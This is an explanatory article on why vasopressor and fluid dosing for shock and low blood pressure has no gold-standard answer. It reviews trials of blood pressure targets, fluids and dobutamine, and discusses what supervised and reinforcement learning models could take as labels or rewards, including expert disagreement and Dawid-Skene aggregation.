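# Learning clinical treatment decisions without a gold standard: labels, conflicting objectives and reward design

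## Shock, blood pressure treatment and learning from data

Machine learning can use the records of past patients to advise on treating new ones. Supervised learning, its most common form in medicine, needs a correct answer for every past case. Many diagnoses have a correct answer, but some treatment decisions do not, such as the dose of a drug that raises a falling blood pressure. Clinicians want to keep blood flowing to the organs without harming the kidneys or giving too much of the drug. These aims conflict, and trials have not settled how to balance them. Reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, uses a score for what happens to the patient instead of a correct answer, so the difficulty becomes choosing the score.

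### Shock and low blood pressure

Shock is a failure of the circulation to deliver enough oxygen to the tissues, which causes cells to malfunction and eventually die. In the MSD Manuals entry *Shock*, Procter divides it into four types by mechanism. In hypovolemic shock, the patient has lost too much blood or other fluid. In distributive shock, the vessels have widened so that a normal volume of blood no longer fills them, as happens in severe infection (septic shock) and severe allergic reactions. In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too weakly. In obstructive shock, something mechanical, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest, stops the heart from filling or emptying properly. A patient can have several types at once. Untreated shock usually kills, and even with treatment, 30 to 40% of patients with septic shock die.

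Low blood pressure, or hypotension, commonly accompanies shock. The usual thresholds are a systolic pressure (the peak during a heartbeat) below 90 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) or a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average in the arteries over a whole heartbeat) below 65 mm Hg. Procter points out, however, that some patients in shock have normal pressure, especially early on, and that some people with low pressure are not in shock. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's guideline, *ESICM guidelines on circulatory shock and hemodynamic monitoring 2025* (Monnet, Messina and colleagues, 2025), lists hypotension as one typical feature of shock, along with a fast heart rate and signs of poor blood flow (abnormal skin, little urine and an altered mental state).

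Blood pressure also falls during surgery in patients who are not in shock. *Acute kidney injury and postoperative delirium*, a 2026 review, gives the main reasons: anaesthetic drugs widen the vessels, the patient may be short of fluid, the ventilator pushes air into the chest under pressure, and the heart may already be weak. How often this happens is hard to establish. *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden* cites a systematic review that found 140 definitions of hypotension during surgery across 130 studies, with reported frequencies from 5% to 99%. An international consensus panel (Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) says in *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* that the condition "remains vaguely defined". Since clinicians have not agreed on when pressure is too low,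 they are unlikely to have agreed on the right dose for raising it.

Clinicians have two main tools, intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Fluids add volume so that the heart ejects more blood with each beat, which *ESICM 2025 Guideline on Fluid Therapy in Adult Critically Ill Patients* gives as the primary goal of fluid therapy. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine and vasopressin, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. For low blood pressure during surgery, Saugel and colleagues recommend choosing treatment by the presumed cause: a vasopressor if the vessels have widened, fluid if volume is low, and other drugs if the heart beats too slowly or too weakly. In septic shock, fluid usually comes first. Procter puts the typical opening dose at 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight over three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult. A vasopressor may follow if the pressure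 stays very low. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can narrow the vessels that supply organs in need of blood.

### What clinicians measure

Organs depend on perfusion, the flow of blood through their tissue, but bedside monitors mostly show pressure. MAP is the inflow pressure for most organs, as Saugel and colleagues explain, but pressure on the outflow side and in the surrounding tissue works against it. If the pressure around an organ is 15 mm Hg and the clinician wants a net 65 mm Hg to drive blood through it, MAP has to be above 80 mm Hg. Even then, the smallest vessels may not carry enough blood. In sepsis, according to *Less-Invasive Hemodynamic and Tissue Perfusion Monitoring in Sepsis and Septic Shock*, normal readings for the circulation as a whole do not necessarily mean better oxygen supply to the tissue.

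Blood tests provide some of the missing information. Lactate builds up when cells run short of oxygen and switch to metabolism that doesn't need it, and doctors read a level above 2 mmol/L as a sign of poor perfusion. Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood, so its level rises when they stop filtering it.

Creatinine is also the main ingredient in the definition of acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function. The international guideline body KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) sets the criteria, which the Scottish Intensive Care Society's *Definition and Staging of AKI* summarises. A patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

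- creatinine rises by at least 26.5 μmol/L within 48 hours
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline within 7 days
- urine output stays below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour for at least 6 hours

Researchers applying this definition still have choices to make. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* (Runge, Grundmann et al., 2025) left out urine output because hospitals seldom record it reliably after surgery, and found AKI in 62 of 697 patients (9%) within three days. The measured rate also depends on the time window. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu et al., 2026) tested a dosing model on 15,835 operations, in which 12% of patients had AKI within three days and 18% at some point in their hospital stay. Just after the damage, creatinine can still be normal, with a drop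 in urine output as the only sign, according to StatPearls' *Acute Kidney Injury* (2026). The definition itself is under revision. KDIGO's guideline page, *Acute Kidney Injury*, describes a 2026 draft that adds markers of structural damage to the measures of function.

Intensive care units use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) for patients with several failing organs. Clinicians grade six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 and add the grades to get a total from 0 to 24, where higher is worse. The circulation grade depends partly on how much vasopressor the patient is getting, so the total reflects treatment as well as illness. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that its designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although high scores are associated with death.

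Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, updated the SOFA score using data from 3.34 million patient encounters. A patient's score can differ between the two versions. Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, calculated both scores for 134,528 admissions to Japanese intensive care units. Among patients with identical SOFA-2 totals, 9.0% died in intensive care when the old score was at least two points higher than the new one, compared with 5.0% when it was at least two points lower.

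### Learning from labelled cases

A supervised model learns from pairs. Each pair consists of a case, meaning what is known about a patient, and a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. In symbols, the cases are x₁ to xₙ, the labels are y₁ to yₙ, and the model is a function f that turns a case into an answer. A loss function L assigns a penalty to each departure from the label, and training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, in many small steps, to bring down the average penalty:

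(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A model can be trained to read a scan of a lump and output the probability that the lump is malignant. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the lump is malignant and the model's output was 0.9, the penalty is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. If the output was 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30, about 20 times as large. The calculation uses the label as the true answer, so if the label is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer just as efficiently.

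Labels for tumours can come from biopsies, in which a doctor removes a piece of the tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Pathologists sometimes disagree, but the profession accepts their finding as the answer, so a scan model that contradicts it counts as wrong. This makes a biopsy a gold standard, meaning an accepted method or judgement that settles the correct answer for a case.

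No test can establish the correct vasopressor dose for a patient. The patient's case is easy to describe (age, heart rate, MAP, the drugs so far), but the label would have to be the correct dose, and the hospital record shows only the dose given and what happened next. It does not show how the same patient would have fared on a different dose. Guidelines fill only some of this gap. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, cite a figure of 9% for the share of treatment recommendations in intensive care that rest on randomized trials.

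Supervised learning is still useful in the operating theatre. Clinicians can tell from creatinine tests whether a patient developed AKI, within the limits above, so a model can learn to predict AKI from labelled cases. But turning a predicted risk of 30% into a dose requires knowing how the risk changes with the dose, what else changes, and how much those other changes matter.

### States, actions and rewards

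Reinforcement learning treats care as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, the state is the information the model has about the patient, and the action is the treatment given. Adiyeke and colleagues, for example, divided operations into 15-minute steps. Their state included age, other illnesses, heart rate, MAP and the total fluid and vasopressor given so far. Their model chose among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

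A policy is a rule that maps the current state to a treatment. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, with the difference that it can take in more detail about the individual patient. The reward is a number, assigned to a step or to the final outcome, that expresses how good it is; Adiyeke and colleagues deducted points for low pressure during the operation and for AKI after it. Adding up the rewards over a patient's course gives the return. Later rewards usually count for a little less:

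return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward counts for about 90% as much if it comes ten steps later. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. In games, a program can do this by trying moves and observing the results. Clinical researchers can't let an untested program try doses on patients, so they mostly work from past records alone, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

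Adiyeke and colleagues consider the method well suited to situations without an agreed ground truth, because it learns from outcomes instead of "predefined labels". It does avoid such labels, but someone still has to decide how many points to deduct for a kidney injury and how many for an hour of low blood pressure.

### One patient, three doses

For example, a patient's blood pressure keeps falling during a six-hour operation, and the anaesthetist can give a low, middle or high dose of vasopressor. All the numbers in this example are invented.

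| Vasopressor dose | Hours with MAP below 65 mm Hg | Risk of AKI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 20% |
| Middle | 3 | 30% |
| High | 0 | 40% |

Real operations are rarely this extreme. In the study by Runge and colleagues, patients who developed AKI had a MAP below 65 for a median of 3.8% of the operation, or about 14 minutes of a six-hour operation. Patients with more low pressure had more AKI in that study, whereas in the table the kidney risk is highest where low pressure is absent. The two are compatible because the study compared patients with each other, did not compare doses, and could not establish what caused the injuries. In the invented patient, the drug harms the kidneys more than the higher pressure helps them.

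Even if the table is exactly right, anaesthetists who agree on every figure in it can choose different doses without any of them making an arithmetic mistake. The high dose is best for blood pressure and worst for the kidneys, the low dose is the reverse, and the middle dose is second on both. Going from the low dose to the high one removes five hours of low pressure and adds 20 percentage points of AKI risk, or four points for each hour. An anaesthetist will prefer the high dose to the low one if they think an hour below 65 is worse than four points of AKI risk, and the low dose if they think it is less bad. Another might accept no more than three hours below 65 and want the smallest kidney risk within that limit, which selects the middle dose.

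Hours of low pressure matter because of the harm they may do to the heart, the brain and other organs. A table that listed those injuries instead of the hours would be better, but the anaesthetists would then have to weigh heart damage, stroke, kidney injury and death against each other. A larger study would not remove their disagreement either, because it would estimate the risks more precisely without determining how many points of kidney risk an hour of low pressure is worth. Training a supervised model requires a label of "low", "middle" or "high" for this patient, and whoever assigns it has to decide that trade-off first.

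## Why blood pressure, organ blood flow and kidney protection conflict

Low blood pressure can injure the kidneys, and so can the vasopressors and fluids that clinicians use to raise it.

### From pressure to flow

Blood flow through an organ depends on the pressure that drives the blood and on the resistance of the vessels:

flow = (inflow pressure − outflow pressure) / resistance

The inflow pressure is close to MAP, and the outflow pressure is roughly the pressure in the veins that drain the organ. Most of the resistance comes from the small arteries, and it rises steeply as they narrow. In an ideal tube, a 10% decrease in diameter raises the resistance by about 50%.

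Healthy kidneys keep their blood flow steady by adjusting the resistance of their small arteries, a process called autoregulation. When mean arterial pressure (MAP) falls, these arteries widen to lower resistance. Once they are fully widened, any further drop in pressure reduces flow. A patient below this threshold needs more pressure, while a patient well above it gains little from an increase. The threshold differs between patients, and clinicians have no routine way to measure it. *One-size MAP does not fit all* (Senussi, 2015) explains that long-standing high blood pressure shifts the whole range over which the kidney can keep flow steady upwards, so a MAP of 65 mm Hg may be enough for one patient and too low for another.

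A vasopressor raises MAP by increasing the resistance of the circulation as a whole. The effect on kidney blood flow depends on how much the kidney's own vessels narrow. Suppose MAP is 55 mm Hg and the pressure in the kidney's veins is 5, which leaves 50 mm Hg to drive blood through the kidney. If a vasopressor raises MAP to 75, the driving pressure rises by 40%, to 70. If the kidney's vessels do not narrow, flow also rises by 40%. If their resistance rises by 40%, flow stays the same. If their resistance rises by 60%, flow falls by about 12%, although the monitor now shows a healthy pressure. Popa writes in *Inotrope in the OR*, a piece for the online kidney medicine journal club NephJC, that whether norepinephrine helps or hurts the kidney's blood flow in sepsis "depends on the patient, the dose and who you ask".

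Fluids increase blood flow without narrowing the vessels, but only up to a point. Once the heart stops responding to fluid, giving more may add little flow while congesting the veins and swelling the tissues, according to NephJC's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026). Venous congestion also lowers the pressure driving blood through the kidneys. At a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg, a rise in venous pressure from 5 to 15 mm Hg cuts this driving pressure from 60 to 50 mm Hg. Each kidney also sits inside a stiff capsule, so when it swells, its tissue squeezes its blood vessels.

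The drug dobutamine makes the heart pump more strongly. It can increase blood flow without narrowing the arteries that supply the organs, but it also speeds up the heart, which then needs more oxygen.

Small experiments on raising blood pressure gave mixed results. *Personalizing blood pressure management in septic shock* describes one by LeDoux and colleagues, in which raising MAP from 65 to 85 mm Hg with norepinephrine did not improve tissue perfusion, and others in which kidneys seemed to do better at a MAP above 70 mm Hg. *Renal autoregulation and blood pressure management in circulatory shock* reports that the same increase appeared to help the smallest vessels in 25 patients with cardiogenic shock. Physiology explains how each treatment could help or harm, but randomized trials are needed to determine whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

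### Trials of blood pressure targets

Three randomized trials compared higher with lower MAP targets. Asfar and colleagues reported the first, SEPSISPAM, in *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (2014). The 65 Trial took place in British intensive care units, and *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* later reanalysed its data. Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues reported the most recent, the Japanese trial OPTPRESS, in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (2025).

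| Trial | Patients analysed | Higher-pressure group | Lower-pressure group | Deaths by 90 days, higher v lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | 776 with septic shock | MAP 80–85 | MAP 65–70 | 43.8% v 42.3% |
| 65 Trial | 2,463 aged 65 or over, with low pressure from widened vessels | Usual care | MAP 60–65 | 43.8% v 41.0% |
| OPTPRESS | 516 aged 65 or over, with septic shock | MAP 80–85 | MAP 65–70 | 39.3% v 28.6% |

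In SEPSISPAM, 36.6% of patients with the high target and 34.0% with the low one had died by day 28, the trial's main outcome. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) ran from a 16% lower to a 38% higher rate of death with the high target. More patients in the high-target group developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm (6.7% against 2.8%, as The Hospitalist reports). But among patients with chronic hypertension, fewer in the high-target group needed renal replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood in place of the kidneys. This is consistent with Senussi's shifted range, although the high target made no difference to how many of these patients died. *Vasopressor Therapy* points out that patients' actual pressures tended to run above the targets, which made the trial a less exact test of those targets.

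The 65 Trial tested whether older patients would do better with less vasopressor. In the lower-pressure group, staff let MAP settle at 60–65 mm Hg, and patients received about a third less of the drugs (a median of 17.7 mg against 26.4 mg, in norepinephrine equivalents). Mortality was 2.85 percentage points lower in this group, with a confidence interval from 6.75 points lower to 1.05 points higher. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval makes serious harm from the lower target unlikely and is compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

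Patients with chronic hypertension did not fit the earlier pattern. In the 65 Trial, 38.2% of them died with the lower blood pressure target and 44.3% with usual care, while mortality among other patients was almost identical in the two groups. The investigators treated this as a hypothesis for further research because they had compared many subgroups, and some will differ by chance.

OPTPRESS produced the clearest result of the three. Endo and colleagues ran it at 29 hospitals, where staff held the assigned target for 72 hours or until the patient no longer needed vasopressors. They planned to enrol 836 patients but stopped at 518 because an interim analysis suggested that the high target was doing harm. By day 90, mortality was 10.7 percentage points higher in the high-target group (confidence interval 2.6 to 18.9). Those patients also spent fewer days alive and free of renal replacement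 therapy, and the high target showed no benefit in people with known chronic hypertension.

The trial may overstate the size of the effect because it stopped early, and trials that do so tend to exaggerate effects. The high-target group was also slightly sicker at the start, with a median SOFA score of 10 against 9, though statistical adjustment gave similar results. The cause of the extra deaths is unclear. If the drugs had reduced blood flow to organs too much, we would expect more deaths from ischemia (a lack of blood supply), but the extra deaths were mostly from sepsis itself. Endo and colleagues mention laboratory evidence that norepinephrine can suppress the immune system and help bacteria grow, and the formula for flow includes neither effect.

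In 2015, *Optimizing mean arterial pressure in septic shock* suggested a MAP of about 75 to 85 mm Hg for patients with chronic hypertension, which was reasonable at the time. The two later trials are evidence against this target in older patients. Both excluded people under 65, so it remains unclear whether younger patients with chronic hypertension would benefit from it.

### Trials of fluids and dobutamine

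Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) compared giving more fluid with starting a vasopressor earlier in ARISE FLUIDS, a trial at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. They randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients whose blood pressure had stayed low after at least a litre of fluid, and analysed 963. In the vasopressor group, staff stopped routine fluid and started the drug at once. In the fluids group, they gave as much as another litre in the first hour, then more if needed, and added a vasopressor later.

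Over the first 24 hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 1,140 ml of fluid and the fluids group 2,248 ml. Both groups then spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, with a confidence interval of 2.7 days either way. Deaths by day 90 were 16.4% in the vasopressor group and 14.4% in the fluids group, a difference that could easily be chance. The main difference was fluid in the lungs, which staff reported in 0.6% of the vasopressor group and 5.0% of the fluids group. Peake and colleagues caution that some of that gap may be reporting bias, because staff knew which treatment each patient was getting.

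The result applies to only some patients with septic shock. Only 1,000 of 2,080 eligible patients entered the trial (Morgenstern, 2026, *ARISE FLUIDS*). Clinicians kept many of the others out because they judged that the patients clearly needed fluid, or that heart or kidney disease made it risky. The trial did not test whether those judgments were right.

The dobutamine trial, which Chu, Xie and colleagues published in *JAMA* in October 2026, tested flow more directly. It included 584 adults who needed surgery for septic shock at 39 hospitals in China. In both groups, anaesthetists adjusted norepinephrine to reach a MAP of 65 mm Hg. One group also received dobutamine at a fixed starting dose, for a median of 155 minutes, until surgery ended. The University of Southampton's *Heart drug combo reduces kidney damage in septic shock surgery* (2026) gives the main results. Fewer than a quarter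 of patients on the combination had new or worsening kidney injury within a week, compared with about 35% on norepinephrine alone, and moderate to severe injuries were roughly half as common. Tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate, affected 41% of patients on the combination and about 30% on norepinephrine alone. The researchers found no increase in cardiac arrest or arrhythmias.

Both groups had the same pressure target, so a higher target cannot explain the kidney benefit. Better blood flow is the natural explanation, though the trial's design does not prove it. NephJC points out that the anaesthetists gave dobutamine to everyone in the intervention group without first checking for a weak heart, so some patients may have had little to gain. It also cautions that earlier trials of kidney protection around surgery reported fewer cases of AKI but left it unclear whether patients were better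 off in ways they would notice.

### What the 2026 guideline recommends

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) publishes the main international guideline on sepsis. Its panel uses "recommend" for strong advice and "suggest" for weaker advice, and grades the certainty of the evidence separately.

| Question | Advice for adults with septic shock | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial MAP target | "Recommend" 65 mm Hg over higher targets | Moderate |
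| Initial MAP range at age 65 or over | "Suggest" 60–65 mm Hg over higher ranges | Low |
| First three hours | "Suggest" at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram | Low |
| Poor perfusion after that fluid | "Suggest" either a liberal or a restrictive approach to more fluid | Low |

The panel adds that nobody can hold MAP at exactly 65 mm Hg, so staying within about 5 mm Hg of it is reasonable. It advises basing decisions about further fluid on the patient's condition and on what the hospital can offer, such as a monitored bed.

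The panel suggests, with very low certainty, either adding dobutamine to norepinephrine or using epinephrine alone when the heart is weak and perfusion stays poor despite enough fluid and pressure. It withheld judgement only on whether to choose dobutamine or a similar drug, milrinone, although Fang, one of the trial's lead researchers, says in the University of Southampton release that the panel had too little data to make a recommendation on dobutamine. The new trial is still important because it tested dobutamine in patients whom the guideline does not cover.

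Clinicians who know the guideline still set different targets. In *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, 12 of the 18 intensive care consultants interviewed said they use 65 mm Hg as standard. One consultant would aim for 60 mm Hg in patients older than 65 years with septic shock, and another would consider about 70 mm Hg in patients with chronic hypertension. Clinicians with the same target can also use different amounts of fluid and vasopressor to reach it, because a pressure target does not specify a dose.

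### Why there is no correct answer

Part of the problem is that the effects of treatment are unknown. The 65 Trial is large by the standards of intensive care, yet its result is compatible with anything from almost seven fewer deaths per 100 patients to one more. Trials also usually compare two broad strategies, whereas a clinician chooses a dose again and again. Adiyeke and colleagues' model had 25 possible actions every 15 minutes, which makes more than 10³³ possible treatment sequences over a six-hour operation.

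Hospital records contain far more variety, but they can mislead. *Comprehensive Management of Blood Pressure in Patients with Septic AKI* cites a study of records from 110 US hospitals in which lower pressure was associated with more AKI, starting at about 65 mm Hg. The lower pressure may have damaged the kidneys, or the sickest patients may have had both low pressure and failing kidneys. In OPTPRESS, 16 patients in the high-target group died before their pressure reached the target, compared with 5 in the other group. In ordinary records, such patients would seem to support a higher target because they had low pressure and died, even though their doctors were trying to raise it. Endo and colleagues conclude that only randomized trials can properly examine the choice of target.

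Effects can also differ between patients. *Vasopressor Therapy* gives this as the likely reason for SEPSISPAM's null result: some patients in the high-target group did not need such a high pressure, and some in the low-target group did. For example, if a high target lowered the risk of death by 9 percentage points in a quarter of patients and raised it by 3 points in the rest, the average effect would be zero. That average would be correct but a poor guide to treating any patient, because a clinician would need to know which group the patient belonged to. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025) looked for such differences in the SEPSISPAM data, and the machine-learning reanalysis of the 65 Trial had a similar aim.

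Finally, people can agree on a treatment's effects but value them differently, like the anaesthetists in the invented example. Dobutamine prevented roughly one kidney injury for every extra case of tachycardia. Most clinicians would probably accept that exchange, because the fast heart rate was temporary. But many kidney injuries are also mild and temporary, and a racing heart is more dangerous for a patient with severe heart disease. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients given early vasopressors had less fluid in the lungs, but 76.5% of them went to intensive care, compared with 67.8% of the fluids group. That difference matters most to hospitals that are short of beds. Guideline panels have to make such judgements too. According to NEJM Clinician, the 2026 sepsis recommendations take account of cost, equity, feasibility and patient values as well as evidence.

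### Would better trials supply a gold standard?

Sometimes one blood pressure target is worse for both survival and kidney function. In OPTPRESS, which studied older patients with septic shock, the high target of 80–85 mm Hg led to more deaths, fewer days alive and off a ventilator, and fewer days alive and off renal replacement therapy. If the result holds up, aiming that high in these patients is a mistake, however one weighs survival against kidney function. The trial does not identify the best lower target or the best dose for a particular patient.

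Larger trials could keep reducing the uncertainty about average effects, but halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many patients. The 65 Trial's interval extended about 3.9 percentage points either side of its estimate. Narrowing it to one point either side would take about 15 times as many patients, or roughly 37,000, just to compare two strategies.

Differences in how patients respond to treatment are harder to measure. Suppose that 40% of patients die in each group of a very large trial. The choice of target may have made no difference to anyone, or the high target may have saved 10% of patients and killed another 10%. Both possibilities produce the same death rates, and the trial can't distinguish them because each patient gets only one of the two treatments. Comparing subgroups helps if the patients who benefit share a measurable trait, such as age or chronic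 hypertension, but each subgroup is smaller than the whole trial, so its estimate is less precise.

Researchers can compare the short-lived effects of several treatments by trying each one on the same patient. NephJC describes a study by Duke and colleagues that gave each patient dopamine, dobutamine and a placebo for five hours each. In the 18 patients analysed, the kidneys cleared creatinine from 97 ml of blood a minute with dobutamine, against 79 ml with the placebo. Researchers can use this design to measure how a patient's kidneys respond over a few hours, but not to compare effects on death or lasting kidney damage, because those can't be reversed before the next treatment.

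People would still disagree about how to value the outcomes even if trials could measure every effect in every patient. Investigators can combine the outcomes into a single score, but they have to decide how much each one counts. Peake and colleagues counted days alive and out of hospital, and gave 0 to anyone who died within 90 days. A patient who went home after a week and died on day 89 scored the same as one who died on the first day or a survivor who never left hospital. The investigators also tried a score of −1 for death and got similar results, but this was a weak test because they compared medians. With about 15% of patients dying and a median of 76 days, any score for death below 76 would leave the plain medians unchanged, but changing the score would change the averages.

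*Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock*, a trial of 1,467 patients, used a ranking instead, with death first, then time on organ support, then length of hospital stay. A survivor therefore counts as doing better than a patient who died, however long the survivor spent on a ventilator. Both methods can be reasonable, but they could favour different treatments when applied to the same patients.

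## What could serve as the label, and where each choice fails

Developers training a supervised model to choose vasopressor doses could take the label from the dose the clinician gave, an expert panel's verdict, a guideline, or the patient's outcome.

### The clinician's recorded dose

Hospital records already contain a dose for every patient, so using the recorded dose as the label takes almost no effort. A model trained on it learns to imitate clinicians by outputting the dose they usually gave in similar states.

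Suppose that for patients in one particular state, half of clinicians give 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine (micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute) and half give 0.3. A common loss for numerical answers is squared error, the square of the gap between the model's output and the label. If the model outputs a dose d, its average penalty is

½ × (d − 0.1)² + ½ × (d − 0.3)²

This comes to 0.02 if d is 0.1 or 0.3, and reaches its minimum of 0.01 at d = 0.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.2. That dose might be a sensible compromise, but no patient in this state received it, so the records contain no evidence of how such patients would do on it.

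A classifier outputs a probability for each of several fixed doses instead of averaging them. If clinicians are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, the logarithmic loss from the tumour example is lowest on average when the classifier gives each of those doses a probability of 50%. These probabilities match the split but don't show which half of the clinicians is right. If developers have the classifier output only the more common dose, an increase from 49% to 51% in the share of clinicians choosing 0.3 can triple the recommended dose without any new information about the patients.

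In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians given exactly the same information about six patients prescribed widely different amounts of fluid and vasopressor. Among the 19 intensive care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the vasopressor dose differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.04 µg/kg/min, and the fluid rate by 217 ml an hour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, seeing an AI system's suggestion shifted the vasopressor dose for the same patients by an average of 0.05 µg/kg/min. If hospitals adopt such systems, their records will contain doses that software influenced, and a model trained on those records will partly imitate the earlier software.

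Records rarely explain why a doctor chose a treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, built a model from 15,653 intensive care stays with low blood pressure. They picked 50 patients whose doctors had not done what the model recommended and read the progress notes from around that time. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for specific actions. Two patients with identical records may have been treated differently because they looked different at the bedside, or because their doctors had different habits or priorities. A model trained to imitate doctors treats all of these differences as the same kind of variation.

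High agreement with clinicians can also be uninformative. In Zhang and colleagues' data, clinicians gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor in 83% of the hourly time steps. A model that never recommended either would match them 83% of the time but would not help any patient who needed treatment.

### An expert panel's verdict

Developers can instead ask several experts to judge the same cases and combine their answers. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant independently rated the same 60 cases by how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). They worked from six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and norepinephrine, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, MAP and heart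 rate.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The consultants' κ on the Glasgow cases was 0.383, which the researchers class as fair. They then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive care dataset. The κ across all 11 models was 0.236. Between pairs of models, it averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

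Some of the disagreement arose because consultants set different thresholds between severity categories. One put 6 of the 60 patients in the most severe category and 2 in the middle one, while another put 1 in the most severe and 22 in the middle. Models could reproduce both consultants' ratings fairly well, so neither consultant seems to have been rating at random. Each model also learned its own consultant's threshold. On the new records, the first consultant's model put 11.2% of cases in the most severe category, and the second's put 1.5% there.

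The usual way to get a single label from such ratings is a majority vote. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, while one trained on the vote of only the consultants whose ratings were easy to reproduce scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking how "learnable" each expert's labels are before seeking a consensus.

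That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A model earned credit for answering A just before a patient left the unit alive and E just before a patient died, but the consultants had rated how ill patients were, not what would happen in the next hour. The filter also favours experts with simple rules, because a consultant who combined the six numbers in a subtler way would be harder to imitate and might be excluded. With only 60 training cases, most of the models performed poorly.

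Sylolypavan and colleagues also looked for a "super expert" who could settle disagreements and concluded that one may not always exist. They could not compare senior consultants with junior ones directly because the ratings were anonymous, so they relied on indirect evidence. They think some of the differences between consultants may be valid and clinically useful.

These consultants only had to rate severity. A panel choosing a dose would disagree in the same way about how ill the patient is, and its vote would also depend on how most members weigh kidney risk against low blood pressure. A different panel could label the same patient differently.

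### Estimating a hidden true answer

Statisticians can combine ratings more carefully than by taking a vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. In their data, described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), a few anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

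The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each case has one true class, which nobody observes. The share of cases whose true class is k is πₖ, and θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. Given the raters' answers a₁, a₂ and so on for a case, the probability that its true class is k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × …

Since π and θ are unknown too, the algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

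For example, three doctors judge whether a patient has an infection, and half of such patients have one. The algorithm estimates that the first doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The first answers yes and the others answer no. The product for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the product for no is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of infection is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, although the majority answered no.

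Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if raters err independently once the true class is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the model's key assumption. Clinicians who trained together may share the same mistakes. If three doctors who are each right 80% of the time agree on one of two answers that were equally likely beforehand, that answer is about 98% likely to be right when they err independently, but only 80% likely when all three are repeating what one teacher told them.

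Medical researchers call the same idea latent class analysis and usually use it to assess diagnostic tests that have no gold standard. They face the same problem with shared errors, because tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same substance in the blood. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring shared errors can bias the estimates. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* reports that the analysis makes tests look more accurate than they are if their errors are positively correlated, though it found no convincing sign of such correlation in its own data. More elaborate models can allow for shared errors if the analyst knows which tests share them.

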